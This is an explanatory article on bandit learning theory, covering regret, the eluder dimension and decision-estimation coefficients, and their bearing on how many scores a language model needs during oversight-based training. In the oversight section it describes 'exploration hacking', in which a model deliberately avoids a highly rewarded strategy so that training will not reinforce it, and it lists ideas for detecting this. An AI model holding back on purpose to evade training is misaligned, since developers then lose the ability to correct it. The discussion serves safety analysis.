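# Eluder dimension and decision-estimation coefficients for bandits with general reward classes

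## Bandits, regret and the difficulty of exploration

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one action from a set and receives a numerical reward for it, but never finds out what rewards the other actions would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts learns about a machine only by playing it. A doctor choosing between two drugs has the same problem, since nobody observes how the patient would have fared on the other drug.

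A language model that writes a response and gets a score for it also faces a bandit problem. Its actions are whole responses, and there are far more of them than anyone could score. The model can learn to write good responses only if the score of one carries information about the scores of others. The eluder dimension and the decision-estimation coefficient measure how much of this information a problem offers.

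### The protocol

Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, set up the basic problem with A actions and T rounds. In round t the learner picks an action a_t, perhaps at random, on the basis of everything it has seen so far. It then receives a reward between 0 and 1, a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the action. Let f\*(a) stand for the average reward of action a, and let a\* be the action with the highest average. The learner's regret is the total it gives up by not playing a\* throughout:

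Regret = Σ [ f\*(a\*) − f\*(a_t) ], summed over the rounds t = 1, …, T.

Suppose one drug cures 70% of patients and another cures 50%. A doctor who alternates between them for 100 patients gives the worse drug to 50 people and loses an average of 0.2 cures on each, so the regret is 10 cures. If the doctor never stops alternating, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. A learner that improves has regret that grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

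This is hard because under bandit feedback the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose. Under full feedback it would see the rewards of all A actions after every round, as an investor sees the closing price of every share, including those not in the portfolio. Foster and Rakhlin illustrate the difference with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2. The second gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better by 1/4 per round on average. A greedy learner tries each action once, then always plays the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the better action gives 0 on its single trial, and the learner never tries it again, losing an average of 1/4 in every remaining round. Under full feedback the same greedy rule would work, because the learner would keep seeing the better action's rewards even when it didn't choose that action, and their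 average would soon rise above 1/2.

The learner has to explore, which means playing actions that do not currently look best. A well-known rule for exploring is optimism, or UCB ("upper confidence bound"). The learner keeps an interval around each action's average reward, wide for actions it has rarely tried, and plays the action whose interval has the highest upper end. That upper end is at least as high as the upper end of the best action's interval, so if the intervals contain the true averages, it is also at least as high as the best action's true average. The loss in a round is therefore at most the width of the chosen action's interval. A large loss is possible only when that interval is wide, and the new observation then narrows it.

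We can bound the regret of this rule by adding up the interval widths. After n tries an interval has a width of about 1/√n, so n tries of a single action contribute at most 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n. The sum over all actions is largest when the T rounds are split evenly among the A actions, which gives A · 2√(T/A) = 2√(AT). Foster and Rakhlin prove this bound for UCB, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order √(AT) on every problem with A unrelated actions. Under full feedback the corresponding rate is √(T log A), so partial feedback replaces log A with A.

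For text that difference is fatal. Take responses of 100 tokens (the word fragments from which language models build text) and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of possible responses is

A = 50,000^100 ≈ 10^470.

Regret can never exceed T, because each round adds at most 1. The bound √(AT) is smaller than T only when T is larger than A, so it gives no information until the learner has collected more than 10^470 scores. The lower bound has the same form, so a better algorithm would not help. The natural logarithm of A, however, is only about 1,082.

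### Reward classes

The lower bound applies to actions with unrelated rewards, but the rewards for different texts are often related. For example, two proofs that differ by a comma should get nearly the same score. To use such knowledge, the learner starts with a reward class F, the set of candidate reward functions.

As a small example, suppose a grader has a checklist of ten items, each worth between 0 and 0.1 points. A response's score is the sum of the points for the items it satisfies. The learner knows the checklist but not how many points each item is worth. Each assignment of points to items is one function in F, and it gives a score to all 10^470 responses.

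Realizability is the assumption that the true reward function f\* belongs to F. In the example, it holds if the grader adds up points for those ten items. It fails if the grader also takes off marks for a rude tone, which no item mentions, and guarantees that assume realizability then no longer apply. In the basic bandit problem the assumption always holds, because F contains every possible function on the A actions. For the same reason, the learner can't infer anything about one action's reward function value from the rewards of other actions.

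Suppose a learner does not choose its actions but is given T randomly drawn ones with their noisy scores, and picks the function in a finite class F that fits them best. Under realizability, its average squared error is at most of order log|F| / T, where |F| is the number of functions in F. This bound does not depend on the number of actions. Supervised learning ordinarily generalizes in this way, as when a model trained on some thousands of labelled pictures can label pictures it has never seen.

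The checklist class is infinite because points can take any value in a range. Its size is usually measured by the covering number, the smallest number of functions such that every member of F lies within a chosen accuracy of one of them. If an accuracy of 0.01 in the total score is enough, each item's points need to be fixed only to within 0.001, which takes 50 evenly spaced values between 0 and 0.1. Ten items then give at most 50^10 functions, or about 10^17, whose natural logarithm is about 39. A few thousand randomly chosen scored responses would therefore bring the average squared error down to around 0.01, up to constants. The logarithm of the covering number grows with the number of unknown quantities in the reward function, which is ten here, but hardly changes with the accuracy.

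### Estimation and exploration

A regret bound for a large set of actions must account for the difficulty of both estimation and exploration. Estimation means identifying the true function in F from the data at hand, and the logarithm of the class size measures its difficulty. Exploration means collecting informative data, and its difficulty is the number of actions the learner must try before any useful signal appears.

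Two locks with four-digit codes show that problems can be equally hard in terms of estimation but differ in how hard they are to explore. The first lock opens or stays shut. Its reward class has 10,000 functions, one for each code, and each function gives 1 to its own code and 0 to all the others. The second lock displays how many of the four digits are right, and the reward is that number divided by four. Its class also has 10,000 functions. The natural logarithm of the class size is about 9.2 for both locks, so they are equally hard by the measure of estimation.

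A thief needs about 5,000 tries on average to open the first lock. The second takes fewer than 40, because the thief can change one digit at a time and see whether the count goes up or down. A thief who tries random codes on the first lock will almost immediately learn to predict that every code fails. This prediction is right for 9,999 of the 10,000 codes, but it doesn't help the thief open the lock. Predicting well on average is therefore not enough to choose good actions, and supervised learning theory covers only prediction.

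Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, a page on a website for explanations of AI alignment, makes much the same distinction. It calls regret "small" when it is logarithmic in the size of the comparison class, and says this is possible when a learner can do off-policy learning, which means evaluating actions other than the ones it takes. The page also acknowledges that such guarantees are crude and do not describe an algorithm's performance well, even when the algorithm was designed to have one. That seems right. An algorithm with a very weak bound may still do well on the problems it is used for, but the reason to trust it would then have to be something other than the bound.

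### Why AI oversight raises the question

Developers train language models partly by having people or other models score their outputs. Scores from a careful overseer are expensive, and the overseer scores only what the model wrote. Some safety arguments depend heavily on how many of these scores a model needs before its average behaviour is good.

These arguments concern what alignment researchers call low-stakes settings, where a small number of decisions cannot do much damage. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines the condition with a formula from a 2021 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Let ρ be the largest loss any single decision can cause, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before its developers retrain it. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Training continues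 during deployment, so the system keeps learning from its mistakes. If the training objective is perfect, the total loss over T decisions, relative to an aligned system, is at most of order ρk√T, so the average loss per decision is at most of order ρk/√T, which goes to zero as T grows.

A bound like this would be little comfort in a high-stakes setting, because it limits the number of errors but not when they occur. Christiano discussed this problem in the comments on an FAQ about his research agenda, published on 1 July 2018. He was proposing to train a model on scores from a stronger overseer, which would consist of many copies of the model working together. A commenter objected that if total regret so far was 1,000 below the proven limit, the next 1,000 answers could all be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Christiano agreed, but replied that he needed only good average performance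 over a long sequence of tasks, and that 1,000 failures would probably be a tiny fraction of training.

The same commenter had found a textbook bound of 2√(d log(d) T), where d is the number of arms, and asked what d corresponded to in Christiano's scheme. If d was the number of hypotheses, it had to be exponentially large, and the model would need exponentially many scores before the guarantee became useful.

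Christiano answered that the two d's in the formula are different quantities that coincide in the textbook case. The d under the logarithm is the size of the hypothesis class, which may well be exponential, but only its logarithm enters the formula. The other d is the difficulty of exploration, which he described as the number of options one has to try at random before being sure of a useful signal. He named Exp4, which follows the advice of N experts, as the simplest algorithm that separates the two. Its regret is of order √(AT log N), so the number of outputs, A, remains outside the logarithm, and Christiano said Exp4 was not a good algorithm for this case. He added that the number of outputs is only an upper limit on the difficulty of exploration. Tighter bounds exist for many problems, but he called the real one "kind of a problem-specific mess".

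Christiano gave two reasons to hope that training would not take exponential time. First, if an expert shows the model a good option in each round, the model does not have to find one by chance, and the difficulty should depend on how accurately it imitates the expert. The overseer in his scheme could supply such demonstrations. Second, exploration turns out to be tractable in many reinforcement learning problems despite their size, for various complicated reasons. He added that developers would be able to see whether exploration was working, so they might not need a proof. This surprised the commenter, who asked whether a method with only an exponential guarantee might meet a hard case later. Christiano thought his approach was unlikely to get stuck on exploration.

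Imitation is the more concrete of the two hopes, and researchers have since taken up a version of it. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) treats question answering as a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context (here the question) before it acts. The answers are the actions, and the reward is 1 or 0. A mathematical question can have millions of correct solutions in different words, and the learner has to produce only one. But demonstrations help only where somebody can already produce a good answer. If the model is supposed to find better answers than its teachers have, it still has to search for them using scores. The second hope is an observation about practice, and it leaves open which features of a problem make exploration tractable and whether rewards over text have them.

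Seven years later, the regret bound in the safety case sketched by Buhl and colleagues still had no term for the number of possible answers or the difficulty of finding good ones. In their proposal, two AI systems debate the answer to a question, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner, in the hope that honest answers become the winning strategy. If debate training reduces the share of mistaken answers to ε′, they claim, continued training during deployment keeps the total loss to order ρk√T + ρε′T. The second term grows in proportion to T, so the average loss per decision settles at about ρε′ and does not go to zero.

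That difficulty lies in an assumption they call exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the models are not missing high reward from strategies they never tried. Their main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a highly rewarded strategy so that training will not reinforce it. They list ideas for detecting it, such as training one debater further while the other stays fixed and checking whether the fixed one's reward drops. But they do not know how to get robust guarantees, and call this "a major gap".

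Exploration can also fail without any such intent, because good strategies are rare and nothing guides the learner towards them. Buhl and colleagues offer what they call weak evidence that this can be avoided. In games small enough to write out as a table, a computer can find the equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the table. Debate is not such a game, as they point out. With responses of 100 tokens, the table would have about 10^470 entries. They also have no good evidence that training will not get stuck at a poor local optimum, and suggest that learning theory might supply some.

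A theory of bandits with general reward classes could fill part of this gap. A developer could use it to estimate whether a learner that explores in earnest needs thousands of scores or more than anyone could ever collect, though it would not detect a model that holds back on purpose. The answer depends on the reward class. With the ten-item checklist, ten responses that each satisfy a different item reveal, apart from noise, what each item is worth and therefore the score of every other response. With the lock that only opens or stays shut, a failed code rules out only that code. Rewards over natural language presumably lie somewhere between these two, and it is not obvious how much the score of one text reveals about the scores of others.

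## Linear rewards and the eluder dimension

Rewards are linear when a known list of d numbers describes each action and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights. The numbers are the action's features. If φ(a) is the feature vector of action a and θ the vector of weights, then

f(a) = θ₁φ₁(a) + θ₂φ₂(a) + … + θ_dφ_d(a).

The ten-item checklist is linear with d = 10. Each feature is 1 if the response satisfies the corresponding item and 0 if not, and the weights are the points. This is why ten well-chosen scores were enough to determine all the others, apart from noise.

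Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, extended this way of counting to arbitrary reward classes. They describe a politician who wants to hide her true position from reporters but must each time tell them something that does not follow from what she has already said. The eluder dimension is the number of statements she can make before the reporters know her position.

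### The definition

Take a reward class F, an accuracy ε, and some actions a₁, …, aₙ whose rewards the learner already knows. Another action a is ε-dependent on them if every pair of functions f and g in F with

√( Σ (f(aᵢ) − g(aᵢ))² ) ≤ ε, summed over i = 1, …, n,

also satisfies f(a) − g(a) ≤ ε. In words, two candidate functions that nearly agree on the old actions must nearly agree on the new one. If some pair nearly agrees on the old actions and still differs by more than ε on the new one, then a is ε-independent of the old actions, and its reward remains uncertain.

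The eluder dimension of F at accuracy ε, or dim for short, is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every action is ε′-independent of those before it. Because ε′ can be any value at least as large as ε, the dimension never decreases as ε shrinks.

Suppose a grader uses a checklist with two items, giving between 0 and 0.5 points for a correct answer and between 0 and 0.5 for an explanation. The score is uncertain for three kinds of response, which contain only the answer, only the explanation, or both. Set ε = 0.1. Let x and y be the differences between two candidate graders in the points they give for the answer and for the explanation. Their scores then differ by x on the first kind of response, by y on the second and by x + y on the third. The table gives the largest difference still possible on each kind for two graders who nearly agree on everything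 scored so far.

| Scored so far | Answer only | Explanation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Answer only | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Answer only, both | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A response is independent if its entry is above 0.1. Scoring an answer-only response limits x to 0.1 but does not limit y, so both kinds of response with an explanation remain independent. In the third row, exact scores for "answer only" and "both" would give the points for the explanation by subtraction, but each score may be slightly off, and the two errors can add up. With x = −0.07 and x + y = 0.07, the graders nearly agree on the two scored responses but differ by 0.14 on the explanation. That response is therefore still independent, and the eluder dimension is three although there are only two unknown weights. If the checklist had a third item,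 a response containing it would also be independent, because none of these scores depends on that item's points.

### A variant and two general bounds

The 2013 definition compares two arbitrary functions in F. Later work mostly uses a variant from *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which compares each function with the true one, f\*. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for each action aᵢ, some function fᵢ in F differs from f\* by more than ε at aᵢ, but its squared differences from f\* on the earlier actions add up to at most ε². The dimension of the class is the largest value over all choices of f\*. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*, point out that the variant is never larger than the original and suffices for all the known applications. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues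 (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, count only functions close to the true one, because the dimension of the whole class can be exponentially large when rewards pass through a logistic curve.

For any class, the dimension is at most the number of actions, because every action is ε-dependent on itself and so cannot appear twice. In the variant, it is also at most the number of functions minus one. Each action in the sequence needs its own fᵢ, because a function that differed from f\* by more than ε at an earlier action no longer qualifies. The function f\* itself never qualifies. If a learner knew that its overseer was one of 1,000 particular graders, the dimension would be at most 999, however many texts there were. For the original definition, Li and colleagues give a limit equal to the number of pairs of functions, which would be 499,500 in this example.

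The two locks from the previous section have equally large classes but very different eluder dimensions. For the lock that only opens or stays shut, each code in any sequence of 9,999 different codes is independent of the earlier ones, because at least two codes are still possible before each try if all the earlier ones failed. The lock that displays the number of correct digits has a linear reward, with one feature for each digit in each position. Different readings are at least 1/4 apart, so for ε below 1/4, two functions that agree to within ε on a code agree on it exactly. The sequence can then have at most 36 independent codes by linear algebra, nine for each position.

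Supervised learning has a measure for classes of yes-or-no functions, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For the lock that only opens or stays shut, the VC dimension is 1, since no two codes can both open it. Russo and Van Roy explain that such a measure is no use to a learner that has to choose its own actions, because that learner needs observations that are guaranteed to be informative. Trying one code could reveal the reward of every other code, but only if the lock opens, which it almost never does.

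The eluder dimension is a worst case over sequences of actions, and a sensible learner may do much better. Suppose a door opens to any push at or above an unknown strength, there are n strengths to choose from, and the reward is 1 if the door opens. The dimension is n because a learner who tries the strengths in increasing order can remain uncertain about each next push. The learner could instead find a best action in one round by starting with the strongest push, which opens the door if any push does.

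### Optimism with a reward class

The UCB rule described earlier keeps a separate interval around the average reward of each action. With a reward class, the learner can instead keep a set of plausible reward functions, and one observation may narrow the intervals of many actions.

At the start of round t, the learner finds the function in F that best fits its data. This least-squares fit, f̂, has the smallest sum of squared errors Σ (f(aᵢ) − rᵢ)² over the earlier rounds, where rᵢ is the reward in round i. The learner then forms a confidence set Fₜ of all functions in F that stay close to f̂ on the actions played so far:

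Fₜ = { f in F : Σ (f(aᵢ) − f̂(aᵢ))² ≤ β }.

For each action, the algorithm finds the highest reward that any function in Fₜ gives, then plays the action for which this value is largest.

The threshold β has to be large enough to keep the true function in the set. In each round, a wrong function's squared error exceeds that of f\* by (f(aᵢ) − f\*(aᵢ))² on average, but noise can hide some of the difference. Russo and Van Roy's *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) contains a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, noise never hides more than half of the accumulated difference plus 4σ² log(1/δ), where σ is the scale of the noise. The least-squares fit has a squared error no larger than that of f\*, so noise must have hidden its whole difference from f\*. For a class of N functions, the guarantee has to hold for all N at once, and this leads to

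β = 8σ² log(N/δ).

For an infinite class, N is the covering number at a very fine accuracy, such as 1/T², and β has a small extra term. For the ten-item checklist, log N was about 39. If scores lie between 0 and 1, σ is at most 1/2, and β is about 89 at 99% confidence. After 10,000 rounds, a function stays in the set only if its typical (root-mean-square) distance from the fit on the actions played is below 0.1.

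As long as Fₜ contains f\*, the earlier argument for separate intervals carries over, with an action's highest and lowest plausible rewards as the ends of its interval:

f\*(a\*) − f\*(aₜ) ≤ max f(aₜ) − min f(aₜ), with both taken over f in Fₜ.

The right-hand side is the width of the confidence set at aₜ, so regret is at most the sum of the widths at the actions the learner played. Uncertainty about the other actions does not add to this bound, which is essential when there are 10^470 of them.

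Russo and Van Roy acknowledge that finding the optimistic action can be exceptionally hard. For text, it would mean searching all possible responses for the one with the highest plausible score. Their analysis also covers Thompson sampling, in which the learner samples a function from the posterior and plays the best action for that function. This learner needs no confidence set, but it still has to find the best text for the sampled function. Its guarantee holds on average over the prior from which f\* is drawn.

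### Why large widths are rare

It remains to bound how often the width at the chosen action can exceed some ε. Russo and Van Roy do this in two counting steps.

If the width at aₜ exceeds ε, then Fₜ contains two functions that differ by more than ε at aₜ. Their squared differences must sum to more than ε² over any group of earlier actions on which aₜ is ε-dependent, since otherwise the functions would differ by at most ε at aₜ. But both functions lie close to the same fit f̂, so their squared differences over all earlier rounds sum to at most 4β. The earlier rounds therefore contain fewer than 4β/ε² disjoint groups on which aₜ is ε-dependent.

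Now take only the rounds in which the width exceeded ε, and sort their actions one by one into K bins. Each action goes into a bin where it is ε-independent of everything already there. No bin can hold more than dim actions, by the definition of the eluder dimension. After at most K · dim actions, then, some action will fit in no bin, which means that it is ε-dependent on K separate groups. We have just seen that K must be smaller than 4β/ε². It follows that

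number of rounds with width above ε ≤ (4β/ε² + 1) · dim.

A width above 0.1 can thus occur about a hundred times as often as a width above 1, but both can occur only finitely many times.

To add up the widths, list them from largest to smallest. If the width in place τ on the list is above ε, then at least τ rounds had a width above ε, and the inequality gives ε ≤ 2√(β · dim / (τ − dim)). For rewards between 0 and 1, the first dim widths on the list add up to at most dim. The others shrink like 1/√τ, so their sum grows like √T:

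Regret ≤ 1 + dim + 4√(β · dim · T), with dim taken at accuracy 1/T.

Since β is proportional to log N, the regret is of order √(dim · log N · T). The logarithm of the covering number accounts for estimation and the eluder dimension for exploration, the two quantities Christiano separated in his reply about the two d's. Researchers still state bounds in these terms, and *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) does so for learning from preferences.

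The bound is not always the best available. If the A actions are unrelated, the eluder dimension is A and log N is of order A up to logarithmic factors, so the bound is roughly A√T, whereas the ordinary UCB analysis gives √(AT). The general proof loses this factor of roughly √A because it uses a single threshold β to keep all the intervals valid at once.

### The dimension of a linear class

In the two-item example, the dimension was larger than the number of weights because small errors could add up. An example with one weight shows how much larger it can be. Let the reward be θx, where θ is unknown and lies between 0 and 1, and x is the degree to which a response satisfies one item, also between 0 and 1. At ε = 0.01, the first action needs an x above 0.01, because otherwise its reward is already known to within ε. Each later action is independent only if its x² is larger than the sum of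 all the earlier x², so this sum more than doubles with each action. The sum starts just above 0.0001 and must be below 1 before the last action, so the sequence can have up to 15 actions. At ε = 0.0001, it can have up to 28. Making ε a hundred times smaller adds only 13 actions, so the dimension grows like log(1/ε).

With d weights the same thing can happen in each of d directions, which suggests a dimension of order d log(1/ε). *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* proves that it cannot be larger. Let S be the greatest possible length of the weight vector, and let every feature vector have length at most 1. The proof keeps track of the matrix

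V = λI + Σ φ(aᵢ)φ(aᵢ)ᵀ, with λ = (ε/2S)²,

which records how much the learner has explored in each direction. If a new action a is ε-independent, two weight vectors exist whose difference ρ satisfies three conditions. Its length is at most 2S, its effects on the old actions have squares adding up to at most ε², and its effect on the new action is above ε. The first two conditions give ρᵀVρ ≤ 2ε². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then yields

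φ(a)ᵀV⁻¹φ(a) > 1/2.

Adding the new action to V multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + φ(a)ᵀV⁻¹φ(a), which is more than 3/2. After n independent actions, the determinant is therefore at least λ^d (3/2)^n. But it cannot grow that fast for long. Each action adds at most 1 to the sum of the matrix's d eigenvalues, and the determinant, which is their product, is largest when they are all equal. It is therefore at most (λ + n/d)^d. Putting the two limits together and taking the d-th root gives

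(3/2)^(n/d) ≤ 1 + (2S/ε)² · n/d.

The left side grows exponentially in n/d and the right side only linearly, so n/d is at most of order log(S/ε). For S = 1 and ε = 0.01, the paper's explicit upper bound is about 56d. The true value in the one-weight example was 15, so the constant is loose, but the d log(1/ε) scaling is correct.

The logarithm of the covering number of a linear class is also of order d log(1/ε), because a cover must approximate each of the d weights to a given accuracy. The bound √(dim · log N · T) therefore becomes d√T, up to logarithms. A lemma in *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* (2021) shows that the factor d is unavoidable when the feature vectors fill a ball. For any learner, some weight vector then leads to regret of at least Rd√T/(6√2), where R is the scale of the noise.

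### How many scores this takes

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average regret per round is d/√T. To bring it down to 0.1, a learner needs T = 100d² scores. For the ten-item checklist this is 10,000.

Ten items are too few to describe the quality of arbitrary text. One could instead take as features the hidden state of a language model, the vector of numbers in which the model encodes the text it has read. In some mid-sized models this vector has 4,096 entries. Then

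T = (4,096 / 0.1)² ≈ 1.7 billion.

Scoring that many responses at one a minute, day and night, would take a person more than 3,000 years. Pacchiano, Lee and Brunskill (2024), in *Experiment Planning with Function Approximation*, give the same formula, d²/ε², for the number of samples needed to find a policy within ε of the best. They also show that a learner that always chooses the action with the largest width can match this rate, even if it has to plan all its experiments before seeing any reward. So the guarantee for optimism is no better than what a learner can achieve without adapting to the scores. For some classes with more structure, they prove that a different adaptive algorithm needs far fewer samples.

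The figure of 1.7 billion rounds is only a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. With R = 1/2, the lower bound from *Parallelizing Contextual Bandits* implies that no learner can guarantee an average regret of 0.1 before about 5.8 million rounds. Including all the constants and logarithms from the general eluder proof raises the estimate to about 10^15 rounds. The true requirement lies between these two bounds.

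Two pieces of evidence favour the lower part of the range. According to *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019), if the learner has n actions to choose from in each round, the regret is of order √(dT log n), up to logarithmic factors in T. For responses of 100 tokens, log n is about 1,082, which is smaller than d = 4,096, so the estimate falls to about 440 million rounds. The second is a simulation in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* with ten features, 100 actions and 1,000 rounds, averaged over 5,000 trials. The formula d√T gives a regret of 316. A UCB algorithm with confidence sets taken from theory had a regret of 340, Thompson sampling had 98, and a UCB algorithm with a hand-tuned confidence width had 69. If the two better algorithms kept the same advantage at d = 4,096, they would need 80 to 160 million scores. That is still far too many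 for a careful human overseer, though perhaps not for an automated one.

All of these numbers assume that the reward is linear in the features. If a grader values an example only when the text also explains it, the reward depends on a product of two features and is no longer linear. The learner can allow for this by using a larger class. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, show that for quadratic functions, which include all products of pairs of features, the eluder dimension is of order d² instead of d. The logarithm of the covering number grows in the same way. With 4,096 features, d² is about 17 million, and the calculation that gave 1.7 billion rounds now gives about 3 × 10^16. The bound still does not depend on the number of possible texts, but it is too large to be useful in practice.

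## Finite sets of actions and the decision-estimation coefficient

Some reward classes allow a better way to explore than optimism. In *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021) looked for the best way to explore any given class by treating a single round as a game. The learner chooses a distribution over actions, and an adversary who knows this distribution chooses the true reward function. The adversary tries to maximize the learner's regret minus a term that grows with the information the learner's actions would reveal. The value of this game is the decision-estimation coefficient, or DEC.

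### One round as a game

The formula uses models, which here means descriptions of how rewards arise, not language models. A model M assigns to each action a a probability distribution M(a) over rewards, with average f^M(a). Let a_M be the action with the highest average under M. For a class 𝓜 of models, the coefficient is

dec_γ(𝓜, M₀) = min over p, max over M in 𝓜, of E[ f^M(a_M) − f^M(a) − γ · D²(M(a), M₀(a)) ],

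where p is the learner's distribution and E is the average when a has distribution p.

The reference model M₀ is the learner's current guess about the rewards. The difference f^M(a_M) − f^M(a) is the regret of playing a for one round if the adversary's model M is true. D² is the squared Hellinger distance between distributions P and Q, the sum of (√P(r) − √Q(r))² over all possible rewards r. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 2 if they have no possible reward in common. For example, if one grader accepts a response with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.6, D² is 0.0101. Telling two distributions apart takes on the order of 1/D² observations, so about a hundred here.

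The number γ sets how much weight information gets relative to regret. At γ = 10, an action that separates M from M₀ by a squared distance of 0.01 offsets 0.1 of regret. The adversary therefore looks for a model that resembles M₀ on the actions the learner is likely to play but has a higher reward on some other action. The learner defends against this by giving some probability to those other actions.

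For many bandit problems, the squared difference between average rewards can replace D². When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this squared difference is never larger than D², so the coefficient defined with it is at least as large as the original, and any upper bound on it also holds for the original. The Hellinger distance matters when rewards carry information beyond their average. Foster and colleagues give the example of a reward whose later decimal places encode which action is best.

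### Unrelated actions

Suppose there are A unrelated actions and every action has an average reward of 1/2 under the reference model. The adversary can pick the action i that the learner is least likely to play, whose probability is at most 1/A, and raise its average to 1/2 + Δ. The learner then loses Δ in almost every round and gains information only when it plays i. Foster and colleagues bound the squared Hellinger distance at i by 3Δ², so the adversary's payoff is at least

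Δ/2 − 3γΔ²/A.

A small Δ causes little regret and a large Δ is easy to detect, so the payoff is highest in between, at Δ = A/(12γ), where it equals A/(48γ). The coefficient is therefore at least of order A/γ. Under full feedback, any action would reveal the change at i, and the coefficient would fall to order 1/γ.

### Inverse-gap weighting

A simple rule, which Abe and Long proposed in 1999, attains the order A/γ. Let f̂(a) be the average reward of a under the reference model, â the action with the highest f̂, and gap(a) = f̂(â) − f̂(a). Inverse-gap weighting plays each action with probability

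p(a) = 1 / (λ + 2γ · gap(a)),

where λ, a number between 1 and A, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a learner chooses among four responses with estimated scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and γ = 10. Then λ = 2, and the four denominators are 2, 4, 6 and 12. The table gives the resulting probabilities and, for each response that the adversary might make the true best one, the outcome of the game with squared differences in place of D².

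| Response | Estimated score | Probability | Regret | Learner's credit | Adversary's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1/2 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1/4 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1/6 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1/12 | 0.15 | 0.275 | −0.125 |

In each row, the adversary does best by raising the true score of that row's response to 0.85 and lowering the other three by 0.05. For response 2, the true scores become 0.75, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.25. The learner then earns 0.70 on average, so its regret is 0.15. Its estimates have an average squared error of 0.0075, which gives a credit of 0.075 at γ = 10. Making response 4 the best causes the same regret, but it requires an error of 0.55 in an estimate that the learner checks once in twelve rounds, so the credit exceeds the regret. The adversary's highest payoff is 0.125, well below A/γ = 0.4.

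The adversary's payoff from making action i the best is f̂(i) − E f̂(a) + (1 − p(i)) / (4γp(i)). The learner's best distribution makes these payoffs equal for all actions and has the same form as above, with 4γ in place of 2γ. If the true scores can be any real numbers, the value of the game is exactly (A − 1)/(4γ) for any estimates. In this example, the value is 0.075.

The learner explores less when γ is larger. At γ = 100, the rule with 2γ gives the four responses probabilities of about 92%, 5%, 2% and 1%.

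The proof that the rule always achieves A/γ, which Foster and Rakhlin set out in their textbook treatment, splits the regret into three parts:

f\*(a\*) − E f\*(a) = [ f̂(â) − E f̂(a) ] + [ E f̂(a) − E f\*(a) ] + [ f\*(a\*) − f̂(â) ].

The first bracket is the expected regret from exploring if the estimates are correct. Each action other than â contributes gap/(λ + 2γ · gap), which is less than 1/(2γ), so the total is at most (A − 1)/(2γ). The second bracket is the average error on the actions played. Since x ≤ 1/(2γ) + γx²/2 for any x, this average is at most 1/(2γ) plus γ/2 times the average squared error.

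The third bracket is the error at the best action a\* minus gap(a\*). The learner may rarely play a\*, so its estimate there may be poor. A weighted version of the same inequality bounds that error by (γ/2) · p(a\*) · (f\*(a\*) − f̂(a\*))² + 1/(2γp(a\*)). The last term is large if p(a\*) is small, but under inverse-gap weighting it equals λ/(2γ) + gap(a\*). The gap cancels, which leaves at most A/(2γ). Adding the three parts gives

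regret of the round ≤ A/γ + γ · E( f̂(a) − f\*(a) )².

### From estimates to decisions

The Estimation-to-Decisions (E2D) algorithm solves this game in every round. At the start of round t, an estimation method computes a model M̂ₜ from all earlier actions and rewards. The learner solves the game with M̂ₜ as the reference model, draws an action from the resulting distribution pₜ, and observes the reward.

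The estimation method has to predict well on the actions the learner plays, even though their distribution keeps changing. If the class has N models, a weighted average of them is enough. All models start with the same weight, and after every round the method multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to the observed reward. The expected sum of squared Hellinger errors over all rounds is then at most log N, however the learner chooses its actions.

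The regret bound follows almost directly from the definition. Let errₜ be the average squared Hellinger distance between the true model and M̂ₜ under pₜ. The regret of round t can be written as

regretₜ = (regretₜ − γ · errₜ) + γ · errₜ.

Under realizability, the true model is one that the adversary could have chosen. The bracket is therefore at most the value of the game, since pₜ is the learner's best distribution. Summing over the rounds gives

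Regret ≤ T · DEC + γ · (total estimation error).

With A actions and N models, this bound is AT/γ + γ log N. The two terms are equal at γ = √(AT / log N), which gives a regret bound of 2√(AT log N). Suppose there are four responses, 1,000 possible graders who each accept or reject, and 10,000 rounds. Then γ is about 76 and the regret is at most about 1,050, or 0.105 per round.

For unrelated actions, this bound is too large by a factor of √A, like the general bound for optimism. Foster and colleagues remove this factor with a second bound, which replaces log N with the logarithm of the number of actions that could be best. This gives √(AT log A), which is still useless for text because of the factor A outside the logarithm.

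Relations between the actions can shrink that factor. For linear rewards with d features, the coefficient is of order d/γ, which together with the estimation term gives the same d√T regret as optimism. More generally, Foster and colleagues show that a small eluder dimension implies a small DEC. But they do not show that the game is always easy to solve, and solving it for text requires minimizing over distributions on 10^470 responses.

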